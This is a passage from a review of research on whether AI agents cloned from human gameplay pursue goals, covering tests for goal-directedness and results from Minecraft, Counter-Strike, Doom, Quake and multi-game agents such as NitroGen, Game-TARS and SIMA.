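Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do after a change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get the best results. It has learnt exactly how well each works in ordinary patients. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models of the disease fit all the earlier data equally well. In one, the first treatment helps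 20% of the new patients and the second helps 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The AI's choice depends on which model it has learnt, and its past choices don't reveal which one that is. Bellot and colleagues also show that past behaviour can sometimes rule out certain decisions, which is easier if the new condition was already common in the old data. They assume that the AI optimises something, but whether a cloned agent does so is in dispute.

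### Tests that change the situation

The following changes could distinguish a clone that pursues an outcome from one that repeats what players did. The examples use an imaginary Minecraft agent.

| Change | An agent that pursues the outcome | An agent that repeats the players' habits |
|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route: a wall stands between the character and the tree, with a gap at the far end | goes through the gap | keeps walking into the wall |
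| Move the target: the trees are now on the other side of the starting point | turns towards the trees | walks to where the trees used to be |
| Set cue against target: diamonds always lay beside a torch, and now the torch is elsewhere | goes to the diamonds | goes to the torch |
| Change the goal given as input: the instruction asks for stone, in a place where players always took wood | looks for stone | chops wood |
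| Make a step unnecessary: the character starts with plenty of planks | goes straight on to crafting | gathers wood first |

An agent that goes to the torch may be pursuing the torch itself, so the test with the cue can also reveal an unintended goal. One could check this by blocking the way to the torch. The last test in the table helps when an apparent goal may be only a step towards a larger one. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can influence a final outcome only through an intermediate one, it looks at least as directed at the intermediate outcome as at the final one. An agent that needs wood to build a house will therefore look at least as directed at the wood as at the house, until someone supplies the wood.

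None of these tests is decisive alone. If the recordings contain many walls with gaps, a clone can get through by habit. If they contain none, it may fail because it lacks the skill. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, advises looking at data coverage when an imitator fails. A good test therefore arranges things in a way that is new to the agent but requires only skills it already knows.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for skill explicitly. They measure how much of its own ability an agent uses for a goal:

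$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

$R$ is the agent's average result, $R_0$ is the result of random actions, and $R_c$ is the result the agent would get by making full use of its abilities. Estimating $R_c$ involves testing each required ability separately. In one task, a language model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights it can measure only imprecisely. Suppose that two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm, that the model measures well enough that it could reach 17 cm, and that it builds towers of 16 cm. Its score is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

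Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. They could estimate heights well when asked for nothing else, but often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the job. All were commercial language models from early 2025 or before, so their training went beyond imitation. The cloned Quake agents that skipped red buttons until someone told them to press them are a rough parallel. Nobody has calculated this score for those agents, but it needs the kind of information a separate test would give, such as whether they can press buttons on request.

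In some tasks, Everitt and colleagues also replaced 20% of the models' actions with random ones. In another test, a tower of blocks collapsed during construction and the model could rebuild it or give up. Persisting after such setbacks suggests a goal, but they warn that language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, so counting how often a model measures a block doesn't distinguish habit from deliberation. This problem is at least as serious for agents cloned from gameplay, which may have learnt to repeat their previous key press.

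In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose training included reinforcement learning, move step by step to a goal square in a maze. Swapping the start and the goal, or rotating the maze, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. A yes-or-no answer would describe this model badly, because it pursued the goal but also had a habit that interfered with it.

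Graded scales allow for partial goal pursuit. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) proposes a test with five dimensions, including purpose, foresight and coherence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces the scale for purpose. At level 0 a system's behaviour is purely reactive, at level 1 the system can restate its goal but is easily redirected, and at level 2 it keeps the goal over a short period. The proposal leaves further validation to future work. At least level 1 would need a different definition for a game clone that outputs only key presses, because it can't restate a goal.

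### Looking inside the network

An agent's internal activity could help distinguish between explanations that all fit its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues trained a second, small network to reconstruct the maze from the language model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed maze, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal but its internal representation of the maze was inaccurate. Some of these moves must have matched by chance, since there are only four possible moves.

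The internal standard also requires that the representation guide the model's actions, and the evidence for this was weaker. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to indicate a different goal position, its moves changed only if they altered all layers at once. They regard the causal link as unproven. Whether networks trained by imitation contain comparable maps or plans is a separate empirical question.

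Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, either from an agent's behaviour or from its internal states. If a black hole will swallow a mouse whichever way it goes, an observer can't distinguish random movement from the pursuit of black holes. The same behaviour can also fit both specific and general goals. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and a cloned Minecraft agent might be after this log, any log or planks. Looking inside the network doesn't remove the problem, because a researcher still has to decide which internal states count as which goal.

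This is a good objection to measuring how goal-directed an agent is with a single number. It is less damaging to the tests in the table, because each of them compares two stated explanations that predict different actions. For instance, replacing the log with planks would distinguish between two of the explanations above, although no finite series of tests will distinguish between all of them.

### If the demonstrator changes goals

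AI safety researchers have debated online whether an imitator of a goal-directed person is itself goal-directed. One participant gave imitation learning as an example of how to build an agent that isn't goal-directed. Another objected that a goal-directed person does new things in new situations, and that an imitator can predict these only by performing the same sort of computation, which would make it goal-directed too. The first replied with a thought experiment in which a person and their imitator both pursue goal X until the person switches to goal Y. If the imitator switches too, the participant argued, it was never directed at X, only at whatever goal the person had.

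Whether an imitator switches goals when the people it imitates do depends on whether it is still being trained. Suppose that players gather wood for weeks, a network is trained on the recordings, and on Monday the players take up mining. If training ended on Sunday, the network will go on gathering wood, because it has no information about the change. If training continues with new recordings every day, the network will take up mining once the recordings include enough of it. The participants agreed on both outcomes. The thought experiment was meant to describe a system that includes the continuing training, whereas the objection was about the finished network.

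A trained network can still change goals if the recordings show when players do so. If players always stop gathering wood at nightfall and build a shelter, the clone may do the same. It would build the shelter even if the players had since decided to sleep outdoors, so the change of goal does not show that it follows their current wishes. Gathering and building may both serve a larger goal, such as keeping the character alive, or the clone may have learnt two habits and a cue for switching between them. Blocking the usual way of building a shelter would help to distinguish these explanations.

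The definition of Kenton and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way. If an update to the game swaps the keys for breaking and placing blocks, a network with fixed weights will probably press the old key in front of the tree, unless it has learnt to notice from earlier frames that its key presses have the wrong effect. If training continues, the players find the new key and the network learns it from their new recordings. The whole system then adapts its policy to the new effects of its actions, but only because the players adapted. Cloned game agents normally run with fixed weights, so they should be judged by what the finished network does.

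## What do agents cloned from gameplay do in the games they were trained on?

Three features of ordinary play are relevant to whether a cloned agent pursues goals: persistence (keeping at a task until it is done), recovery after a disturbance, and sequencing (doing subtasks in an order that works). An agent could show all three out of habit, because the recordings it was trained on contain them. But if it lacks them even in the game it was trained on, a goal would help explain little of its behaviour.

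### Early clones in shooters and StarCraft II

In *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, Pearce and Zhu (2021) trained an agent for a mode of Counter-Strike in which two teams shoot at each other and dead players return at a random place. They could not access other players' inputs, so their software joined public servers as a spectator and recorded 5.5 million frames, or 95 hours. A hand-written program then inferred the players' actions, for example that a player had fired if their ammunition had gone down. They then fine-tuned the agent on 3.3 hours of play by one strong player, whose actions were recorded exactly.

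| | Kills per death against medium built-in bots | Kills per death against people |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cloned from public servers | 1.04 | 0.22 |
| The same agent after fine-tuning | 2.09 | 0.59 |
| Casual player | 2.48 | 0.64 |
| Strong player | 4.33 | 2.34 |

The first agent was about as good as the medium bots, and the fine-tuned one came close to a casual player, although the human figures each come from only ten minutes of play. The fine-tuned agent can carry out short sequences of actions. It reloads at sensible moments, even though the ammunition count is outside the part of the screen it receives, and occasionally moves behind cover to do so.

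The agent is much less persistent, and quickly forgets an enemy who disappears behind cover. The network has a memory, but training reset it every six seconds, so the network was never trained to remember anything for longer. An earlier version without this memory often got stuck in doors and corners. The final version mostly avoids that, but about once in ten minutes it still gets stuck and can't escape. It also moves badly in a corner of the map that people rarely visit, as one would expect from compounding error. Pearce and Zhu tested the agent's score, style and play on new maps, but didn't deliberately block its way or move its targets.

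Some of the agent's habits are of no use to it. It pauses in the middle of a turn, as a person does when their mouse reaches the edge of the mouse pad, even though the agent has no such limit. Before fine-tuning, it also sometimes shot at chickens. Copying explains these habits much better than a goal of winning does.

Outcomes had some influence on this agent. The recording software followed whichever player was doing best, and the training used fewer of the sequences in which the player killed nobody. The network also learnt to predict a score made up of kills, deaths and shots fired. The agent did not use this prediction to choose actions, but Pearce and Zhu think it may have helped the network learn.

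The agent played much worse on new maps. Its kills per death fell from 2.09 on the original map to between 0.13 and 0.25 on three other Counter-Strike maps. Ten minutes of demonstrations on each new map raised the ratio to between 0.31 and 0.52. More data from the original map did not always help. The agent did worse when trained on recordings with every weapon than on only the 28% with one particular rifle, probably because players with sniper rifles move and aim differently.

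StarCraft II requires much longer sequences. Players gather resources, build a base and command an army, and those who build in the wrong order usually lose. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) first cloned human play from 971,000 recorded games, then reached the game's highest level through reinforcement learning. According to Pearce and Zhu, the cloned agent ranked in the top 16% of human players before reinforcement learning. It could hardly have ranked that high without getting long sequences roughly right, so this is the best evidence of sequencing among the early clones. However, the rank alone doesn't show whether the agent adapted its plans to its opponent or mostly replayed common ones.

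In *Behavioural Cloning in VizDoom* (2024), Spick, Bradley and colleagues at Sony used far less data to study whether clones of different people play differently. They recorded about 541,000 frames of ten people playing Doom against each other and trained separate agents on three of the best players. One of these players mostly avoided the dangerous centre of the map. The clone did too, and died 7.6 times per game on average. Another player rushed to the centre, and that clone did more damage but died 10.9 times. The same training objective, applied to different recordings, produced both styles, which an observer might call cautious and aggressive.

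The best agent, trained on the top three players together, averaged 11 kills in three minutes. Spick and colleagues describe this as roughly the level of an average player in their data. The six people who played most averaged about 13 kills per match, but they were fighting each other, whereas the agent was fighting the game's built-in bots. Besides the image a person sees, the agent received a map of distances and another that marked objects. With the image alone, it moved around well but did not become good at finding and shooting opponents. The researchers did not use a reward to adjust the network's weights, but they did choose between versions of the network by how much damage each did in live games.

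These clones navigated well until they met a situation that the recordings didn't contain, such as being stuck against a wall, where they stayed until they found a way out. Spick and colleagues also trained agents by reinforcement learning. These agents headed for the centre and used its pillars as cover, much as the best human players did, but they turned the camera far more abruptly. The clones' camera speeds were much closer to those of human players.

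A bomb-planting game tests sequencing better than shooting alone does. In *Human-like Bots for Tactical Shooters Using Compute-Efficient Sensors*, Justesen, Kaselimi and colleagues (2025) cloned human play in a game for two teams of two, where the attackers have to take a bomb to a site, plant it and stop the defenders from defusing it. The bots don't have to remember much of this, because their inputs include the location of the site, whether they or a teammate has the bomb, and how much time is left. People who watched recordings found the bots humanlike, but that doesn't show that they are persistent.

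### Video PreTraining and its purely cloned agent

Pearce and Zhu could infer actions from game data, and DeepMind had logs of them. Baker and colleagues had only video, so they estimated the key presses with a second network, an *inverse dynamics model*:

$$p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, \dots, o_T)$$

A policy receives only the frames up to $o_t$, so it has to predict what the player will do. The inverse dynamics model also receives the later frames, up to the end of the clip at $T$, which show what happened. For example, it is hard to predict whether a player is about to open the inventory, but once the inventory is on the screen, it is obvious which key they pressed. Because its task is so much easier, the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundred times less data than a cloned policy.

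Paid players recorded 1,962 hours of Minecraft with their exact inputs. A model trained on these recordings correctly identified 90.6% of key presses in recordings outside its training data. The researchers then collected about 270,000 hours of video from the internet and kept about 70,000, discarding footage with overlays such as the player's face and footage from modes where players don't have to start from nothing. They used the model to label the remaining video with estimated actions, then trained a policy with half a billion parameters to predict those actions by plain behaviour cloning.

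Baker and colleagues tested this policy before any further training, in 2,500 games of an hour each. Besides chopping down trees, making planks and hunting, it made sticks and occasionally built a crafting table, which players need for most tools. It killed zombies, ate berries and took items from village chests. It also climbed by repeatedly jumping and placing a block under itself. The agent can therefore persist for at least the three seconds it takes to break a log, and it sometimes completes the sequence of steps for making a crafting table, which takes a proficient player 50 seconds.

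The agent rarely completes that sequence, though. It made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, whereas the paid players made 5.44. Errors in the estimated key presses are probably not the main reason. In a separate test on a smaller set of videos, training the inverse dynamics model on more than 100 hours of recordings hardly improved crafting, and the main policy used labels from a model trained on nearly 20 times that amount.

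Two other explanations are more plausible, and both may be true. One is that the chance of failure grows with each step. If making a table took five steps and the agent managed each with a probability of 70%, it would succeed in only 17% of attempts. The other is that the agent may rarely try to make a table. The policy copies many different players, many of whom were exploring, fighting or building something at any given moment. It is trained only to predict what such a player would do next, so a long walk through the woods can be as good a prediction as opening the crafting menu.

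### What further cloning and reinforcement learning added

The table below shows how far the agent got at each stage of training.

| Item | Median time for a proficient player | Stage at which the agent first made it |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 50 seconds (970 actions) | cloning from 70,000 hours of video |
| Wooden tools | 1.2 minutes (1,390 actions) | further cloning from house-building |
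| Stone tools | 2.3 minutes (2,790 actions) | further cloning from house-building |
| Diamond pickaxe | over 20 minutes (24,000 actions) | reinforcement learning |

Baker and colleagues fine-tuned the agent by cloning in two ways, one of which used videos whose descriptions suggested the start of a new game. The agent then made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and collected 4.3 times as many logs, but did nothing new. These videos were already part of the 70,000 hours of training data, so fine-tuning added no new examples. The agent crafted more because the training now focused on players who were just starting out. This supports the second explanation, that the original agent could do these things more often than it did.

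For the other version, paid players had ten minutes to build a simple house from scratch. Fine-tuning on these recordings produced 213 times as many crafting tables, and the agent also made wooden and stone tools. To make a stone tool, it has to place a crafting table, open it, make a wooden pickaxe, mine some stone and use a table again. This is the longest sequence that Baker and colleagues report achieving by cloning alone. The agent made stone tools only when its earlier, broad training had covered the full 70,000 hours.

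If the 213-fold increase applies to the hourly rate given above, the agent was making about 40 tables an hour, over seven times as many as the paid players made in ordinary play. The increase is less impressive than it sounds because tables can be reused, so a player who wanted to build a house would have little reason to make so many. A likely explanation is that the agent kept repeating the opening of a ten-minute session, although nobody tested this by giving it a table at the start.

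The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the agent what it had not learned from cloning. The agent had ten minutes to obtain a diamond pickaxe, and the researchers specified the subtasks by rewarding it for each item on the way, such as logs, planks and iron. Training took about 1.3 million games, or more than 20 years of playing time, and used a network about half the size of the main one.

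The result depended heavily on the cloning that came before:

- Starting from random weights, the agent got almost no reward and never learnt to collect logs reliably.
- Starting from the broadly cloned agent, it learnt to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but not to smelt the ore.
- Starting from the agent fine-tuned on early-game videos, it made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, collected diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%.

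People given the same task managed these in 57%, 15% and 12% of games. The training also penalised the agent for moving too far from the cloned policy. Without this penalty, it got stuck at the early items, probably because it lost skills learned from the recordings before those skills became useful.

The rewarded agent looks much more purposeful than the clone. It returned to crafting tables it had placed earlier, and used its old wooden pickaxes as fuel when it moved on to iron tools. Baker and colleagues counted the items their agents obtained in ordinary games, but did not disturb the purely cloned agent in a controlled way, so the only evidence of its ability to recover is how it got around natural terrain.

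### Goal-conditioned cloning

None of the Minecraft agents above can be told what to do. In a preliminary experiment, Baker and colleagues gave the network the words spoken in the videos as an extra input, but this made it only weakly steerable. In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) got far more control from the same kind of recordings.

*Hindsight relabelling* assigns goals to gameplay after it has been recorded. Suppose a player wanders through a forest, chops down a tree and then digs a hole. The method picks a later moment, such as when the log drops, and attaches a summary of that scene to all the frames leading up to it, as if it had been the goal. It then picks another moment, perhaps when the player is in the hole, and labels the next stretch of frames in the same way. The player need not have intended any of this, so someone who falls into a lake by accident still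 provides an example of how to get into the water.

Training then works as before, except that the network also receives the goal:

$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, z_1, \dots, z_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the goal attached to step $t$, a list of numbers that summarises 16 frames of video. The agent is still trained by behaviour cloning and gets no reward for reaching the goal. After training, the user can supply any scene as the goal. A second network translates written instructions into such summaries, so the agent can also follow text.

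Training in this way was not enough to make the agent obedient. It often ignored the goal and carried on as players usually do. Lifshitz and colleagues therefore exaggerate the difference that the goal makes. At each step, they compute the network's scores for the possible actions with the goal and without it, and combine them:

$$\text{score} = (1+\lambda)\, f(\text{frames}, \text{goal}) - \lambda\, f(\text{frames})$$

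Suppose the score for attacking is 0.5 higher than the score for walking on when the goal is wood, and 0.3 higher when there is no goal. If these were the only two actions, the agent would attack 62% of the time with the goal and 57% without it, so the goal would hardly matter. With $\lambda = 6$, the difference in scores becomes 7 × 0.5 − 6 × 0.3 = 1.7, and the agent would attack 85% of the time. In tests, this correction increased the amount of wood the agent collected 15-fold and the amount of dirt 7.5-fold.

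With a suitable instruction, the finished agent collected 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood as an agent given no goal. It also changed course when the instruction changed. When asked for dirt, it started digging at once, and when then asked for a tower, it began to use up the dirt and climb. It therefore passed the test of changing the goal given as input, since an agent that only repeated the most common behaviour in that situation would have carried on digging.

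However, the goals had to be short-term. The main tasks took at most two and a half minutes and needed no intermediate steps. When Lifshitz and colleagues asked only for a tower or for planks, the agent almost always failed. When they first asked it to gather the material, it built a tower in 50% of attempts and made planks in 70%. So the agent had the skills for both steps, but it usually didn't gather the material first, such as a log for planks, unless it was told to.

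In one partial exception, an agent asked for a tower did gather logs and build a small one after enough training. Lifshitz and colleagues suspect that this was because the video used as the goal showed a tower made of logs. If so, the agent may have been reproducing what it saw in the goal more than planning how to reach it. The program also helped the agent persist by giving it the goal again at every frame, whereas the purely cloned agent of Baker and colleagues had to keep track of any aim through its own memory.

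The best version of STEVE-1 was also not purely cloned, because it started from a Minecraft agent that had already undergone reinforcement learning. In addition, 15 million of its 54 million training frames came from games played by Baker and colleagues' agents. Versions that started from purely cloned agents could also find and chop down trees, but one trained from scratch could not. The ability to follow short instructions therefore doesn't seem to depend on reward, though the reported success rates may depend on it.

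More recent instruction-following agents need fewer recordings of people. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) presents a four-billion-parameter model cloned from 150 hours of computer-generated demonstrations. On OpenHA, a test of following instructions, it succeeded in 69.6% of tasks, compared with 64.5% for the best earlier trained game agent, whose training included about 22,000 hours of data. The new model combines images, language and actions, so some of its success may come from knowledge of language rather than from the demonstrations.

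### General agents and a specialist in Quake

*Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) describes a single network that plays many Roblox and old MS-DOS games, cloned from recorded play and from videos labelled by an inverse dynamics model. The researchers judged that it plays most of the games it was trained on at the level of a novice. They relied on their own impression because they had not yet built automatic tests for so many games, and they didn't measure persistence or recovery.

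To avoid the copycat problem, the network's earlier actions were left out of its input. This was a drawback in a racing game where players shift into gear at some point during the countdown. The longer a player has waited, the more likely they are to shift, but the network can't learn this pattern without information about whether it has already shifted.

The larger agents from the 2026 scaling study by Yue and colleagues receive their earlier actions as well as the last 200 frames, or about ten seconds. The researchers describe their best model as competitive with human players in a variety of 3D games. *Cortex* reports an outside test of the smallest model, which never finished the first level of Quake in five two-minute attempts and seldom got beyond the opening. In one attempt it stood still for 34.5 seconds. That would fit the copycat problem, but the test didn't establish the cause.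 The test also doesn't refute the claim about the best model, which is eight times as large.

The test compared this general agent with a specialist cloned from about 475 hours of Quake alone. The specialist receives only four frames spanning 0.3 seconds, with no instructions or record of its earlier actions. In all 40 attempts, it got past the opening door and the button room and reached the descent beyond, and in 38 it killed at least one enemy. So an agent with almost no memory can complete a fairly long sequence of subtasks if each new view is enough to indicate the next subtask. But the specialist never finished the level, and it died in 33 attempts.

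The general agent struggled at the start of the level, but when the researcher loaded a saved game from beyond the opening, it got about as far as the specialist, or slightly further. Each agent had only five attempts, but the result suggests that a single starting point can be a poor test of persistence, because an agent that fails early never reaches the rest of the level.

*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) describes a small network cloned from 80,000 time steps of human play in a table-top game where each player moves a peg to knock a ball into the other's goal. The network followed the ball and reacted when the ball changed direction. But once a collision had pushed its peg somewhere the human players never went, it could not recover and drifted to the wall.

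More demonstrations did not make the clone better at winning. In a separate experiment with computer-generated demonstrations, the researchers increased the data from 80,000 to 5 million steps, but the clone's average result stayed the same distance below the demonstrator's. The clone with the most data touched the ball more often and moved more responsively, but its goal difference was no better. The network had only two layers of 64 units and may have been too small to benefit from more data. The researchers have not yet isolated the opponent's effect.

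## Do cloned agents carry their skills to games they have never seen?

Pearce and Zhu's Counter-Strike agent lost most of its skill on new maps of the same game. A different game can also change the visuals, the rules, the buttons and what counts as success. Some developers nevertheless report that their agents transfer to "unseen" games. They call a game "unseen" both when the agent never trained on it and when the agent first received some recordings of it. Many of these agents also start from a pretrained language model, which may have been trained on guides to the game and can at least read its menus.

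### NitroGen, an agent cloned from a thousand games

The agent in *NitroGen* shows most clearly what cloning itself contributes, because it learnt to play from recordings alone, without instructions or reward. Its image-processing part is SigLIP 2, a type of network developed by matching pictures with text, so some of the agent's visual recognition may come from that. The developers, at NVIDIA and several universities, collected 71,000 hours of videos in which a picture of the player's gamepad lights up with each button press. A program found the gamepad on the screen and read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames in a test.

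The developers removed stretches in which players pressed few buttons, because the network otherwise learnt to do nothing too often. That left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games, although 15 of the games account for over a third of the total. They also covered the picture of the gamepad in the training frames so that the network could not simply copy the players' actions from it, as a cloned driving agent can learn to brake whenever it sees that the brake light is on.

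The network has half a billion parameters, looks at a single frame and outputs the next 16 states of the gamepad. Joysticks can take any position in a range, so the developers trained it with a method called flow matching instead of the usual log probabilities:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(a_s, o, s) - (a - \epsilon) \big\|^2, \qquad a_s = (1-s)\,\epsilon + s\,a$$

Here $a$ is the recorded block of actions, $\epsilon$ is random noise, $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how the two are mixed, $o$ is the frame and $v_\theta$ is the network's output. Suppose the player held the stick at 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. When $s$ is 0.5, the mixture is 0.2 and the correct output is 1.2, the recorded position minus the noise. During play, the program starts from fresh noise and uses the network's outputs to move it in 16 small steps. With perfect outputs, −0.4 would end up at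 0.8. Different noise can lead to different actions, so the network can still imitate players who vary. The network is still trained to reproduce what the player did, so this is behaviour cloning with a different loss.

Extra frames didn't help, so the agent, like the agents of Kanervisto and colleagues, has no memory from one block of actions to the next. Its developers describe it as a fast-reacting system that can't plan far ahead.

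The agent attempted 30 tasks in 10 games: 11 fights, 10 navigation tasks and 9 tasks built on a mechanic specific to the game. It had five attempts at each task, and people judged whether it succeeded. The software froze the game while the network computed. The agent completed a fair share of tasks in games of very different styles. But this network had trained on the entire dataset, so the test doesn't show how it performs in a game missing from its training recordings.

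The results give some evidence about new levels. Some of the games have fixed layouts, which the agent may have seen in the videos, and others generate new layouts for every session. The developers found no significant difference between the two groups. An agent that replayed memorised routes should have done worse on the generated levels, so this counts against pure memorisation. But each game had only 15 attempts, and an agent with a true success rate of 50% could easily score 37% or 63% by chance. The two groups also contained different games, which may not have been equally hard.

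### What "unseen" means in the NitroGen results

To test transfer to a new game, the developers retrained the network with one game left out, then fine-tuned it on a limited set of recordings from that game. They compared it with a network of the same design trained only on those recordings, using the same amount of compute. They ran this test on two games, a roguelike (a game with randomly generated levels) seen from above at an angle and a 3D action role-playing game.

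| Test after fine-tuning on the left-out game | Relative gain from earlier training on other games |
|---|---|
| Roguelike, average over different amounts of data | 10% |
| Action role-playing game, average over different amounts of data | 25% |
| Action role-playing game with 30 hours of data: combat | 52% |
| The same: navigation | 25% |
| The same: mechanics peculiar to the game | 5% |

These gains are relative. If the network without earlier training completed 40% of tasks, a gain of 10% would raise that to 44%, and a gain of 52% to about 61%.

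When the developers write that NitroGen "transfers effectively to unseen games", they are therefore describing a head start in learning. Both networks had trained on demonstrations of the new game before being tested, and the experiment doesn't measure how the agent would have played without those demonstrations. Earlier training did help, and it helped more in the action role-playing game than in the roguelike. The developers think this is because action role-playing games make up 35% of the training hours. Within the action role-playing game, earlier training helped a lot with fighting and moving about, which many games share, and hardly at all with what was unique to that game.

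NVIDIA has released the weights, so others can check these claims. *Cortex* runs the released network in Quake and reports that it outputs 18 actions at a time, while the published description gives 16. Outside tests therefore examine a slightly different agent from the one described.

### One set of controls for every game

NitroGen could learn from a thousand games because its outputs are the same 16 buttons and two sticks in every game. If each game had its own list of actions, action 3 might mean "jump" in one and "open the map" in another, and what the network learnt about action 3 in the first game would be wrong in the second. Giving each game a separate set of outputs would avoid this, but the outputs for a new game would start untrained. With a common gamepad, a network that has learnt to push the left stick towards a doorway can do so in a new game without further training.

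Cloned skills carry over to new games only because game designers follow conventions. Suppose that one button makes the character jump in nine out of ten similar-looking games, and a different button does in the tenth. A clone that copies these proportions will press the wrong button nine times out of ten in a new game of the rarer kind. A person would notice the mistake after one or two tries, but the NitroGen agent can't, because its only input is the current frame. If the character is still standing in front of a gap after a failed attempt to jump, the frame looks the same as before, so the agent chooses between the buttons with the same probabilities.

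ByteDance had this problem with its *Game-TARS* agent, which uses a keyboard and mouse. Even when the instructions gave the up arrow as the jump key, the agent might press the space bar, the jump key in most of its training games. It also pressed W, the usual key for walking forward, whatever was on the screen.

To remedy this, the developers swapped keys at random in the recordings and stated the new assignment in the instructions. In one sequence, X might replace W as the key for moving forward, so the network could predict the right key only from the instructions. They also multiplied all mouse movements in a sequence by a random factor, so the network had to infer the sensitivity from how earlier movements had turned the view. For keys whose effect is hard to describe, they supplied short video clips of the key press and its result. All these remedies depend on text or on a history of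 frames, neither of which NitroGen has.

A programmer can also translate the controls by hand. *GameWAM* (2026) describes an agent trained on Minecraft and then run, without further training, in VoxeLibre, a related game with different graphics. A fixed program converted one game's controls into the other's, and the test left out tasks involving menus because the menus differ too much. In 20 attempts at each task, the agent chopped down a tree in 85% and placed a block in 80%, but killed a cow in only 10%. The agent is a "world action model", so the results are only indirect evidence about plain cloning. The paper presents the test as a diagnostic and doesn't claim broad transfer. Still, the tree result suggests that an agent can carry over a good deal of skill between closely related games once someone has translated the controls.

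### Game-TARS in web games and Doom

ByteDance did test its agent zero-shot. The agent began as a pretrained vision-language model, which takes in images and text. It then trained on more than 20,000 hours of play, plus image captions, questions about pictures, and records of programming and office work. Some players spoke their thoughts aloud, and the model learnt to produce such thoughts as text between key presses.

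One stage of its training is called "reinforcement fine-tuning", but it doesn't reward success in the game. The model writes a thought and then predicts an action, and the developers keep the thought for further training only if the action matches what the human player did. They would therefore discard a thought that led to a better move than the player's. All of the game training was imitation, applied to a model that had already learned a great deal.

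The developers tested the agent on four browser games that were new to it, comparing its best score from five attempts with the best score of at least four people who had never played them. It beat the people in a jumping game and a flying game, and the developers describe its play as near-human or better in most of the four. But the agent was given the basic rules and controls in its instructions, and the games paused while it computed, which is an advantage in games that test reactions.

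On four maps of the shooter Doom, the agent outscored GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost everywhere. It peeked round corners and dodged projectiles. It had trained on other shooters, though not on Doom. The comparison did not include human players, and the three other models are general-purpose models from 2025.

Later measurements show how much the pausing can matter. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a test by the developers of Gamer, another agent trained on gameplay. They compared the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol with a small version of Gamer, before its reinforcement learning, across four sets of games. When the games waited for the model to act, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52.1 points and Gamer 33.9. When the games didn't wait, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 17.6 and Gamer 29.5.

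ByteDance also measured what written thoughts contribute:

| When the model writes thoughts | Minecraft, success rate | Doom, score | Racing game, time (lower is better) | 2048, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55% | 13.2 | 12.4 seconds | 445 |
| At every step | 45% | 7.2 | 11.3 seconds | 986 |
| At selected steps | 63% | 11.5 | 9.3 seconds | 924 |

Writing out its thoughts doubled the agent's score in 2048, a sliding-number puzzle, but in Doom the agent did best without them. Constant thinking hurt partly because the model sometimes wrote that it had already reached its goal and then stopped trying. Written reasoning helps a lot in a puzzle that needs planning, but fast play in an unfamiliar shooter doesn't seem to depend on it.

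In Minecraft, which was one of the training games, adding 200 billion tokens of data from other games raised the success rate from 42% to 65%. Also adding captions, questions about images and records of other computer work raised it to 72%. All these versions started from a pretrained model, so the comparison doesn't test how an agent trained from scratch would perform.

### SIMA and SIMA 2

Google DeepMind's two SIMA agents come closer to answering that. The first (2024), which *NitroGen* counts among the agents trained by behaviour cloning, follows short instructions such as "Go to the campfire". It used pretrained image networks but learnt language only from the descriptions attached to the recordings it was trained on. Its successor (*SIMA 2*, 2025) is a version of the language model Gemini Flash-Lite. DeepMind fine-tuned it on human gameplay and on a smaller set of examples to which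 another Gemini model had added reasoning and dialogue. DeepMind then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing tasks in the training games.

DeepMind tested both agents in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, and on 50 kinds of task in Minecraft. Neither agent had trained on either game.

| | First SIMA | SIMA 2 | People on their first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
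| ASKA | only the most basic tasks, such as opening the map | over 10 percentage points better than the first SIMA | about 32% success on 25 tasks |
| Minecraft | success in 2 kinds of task: collecting dirt and fighting a spider | success in 26 kinds of task | about 19% success on 16 tasks |

The first SIMA did badly in Minecraft, the closest thing here to a zero-shot test of a cloned agent without a language model. It had already learned to walk, collect things and fight in other 3D games. DeepMind suspects that Minecraft's blocky graphics and the knowledge its tasks require were both obstacles.

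The human figures are low because the tasks are hard for newcomers, who received only written instructions on the basic rules and controls. DeepMind counted only first attempts because people learn a game within two or three tasks. It also warns against comparing the agents and the people too directly. The people more often ran out of time, while the agents tended to fail because they explored poorly.

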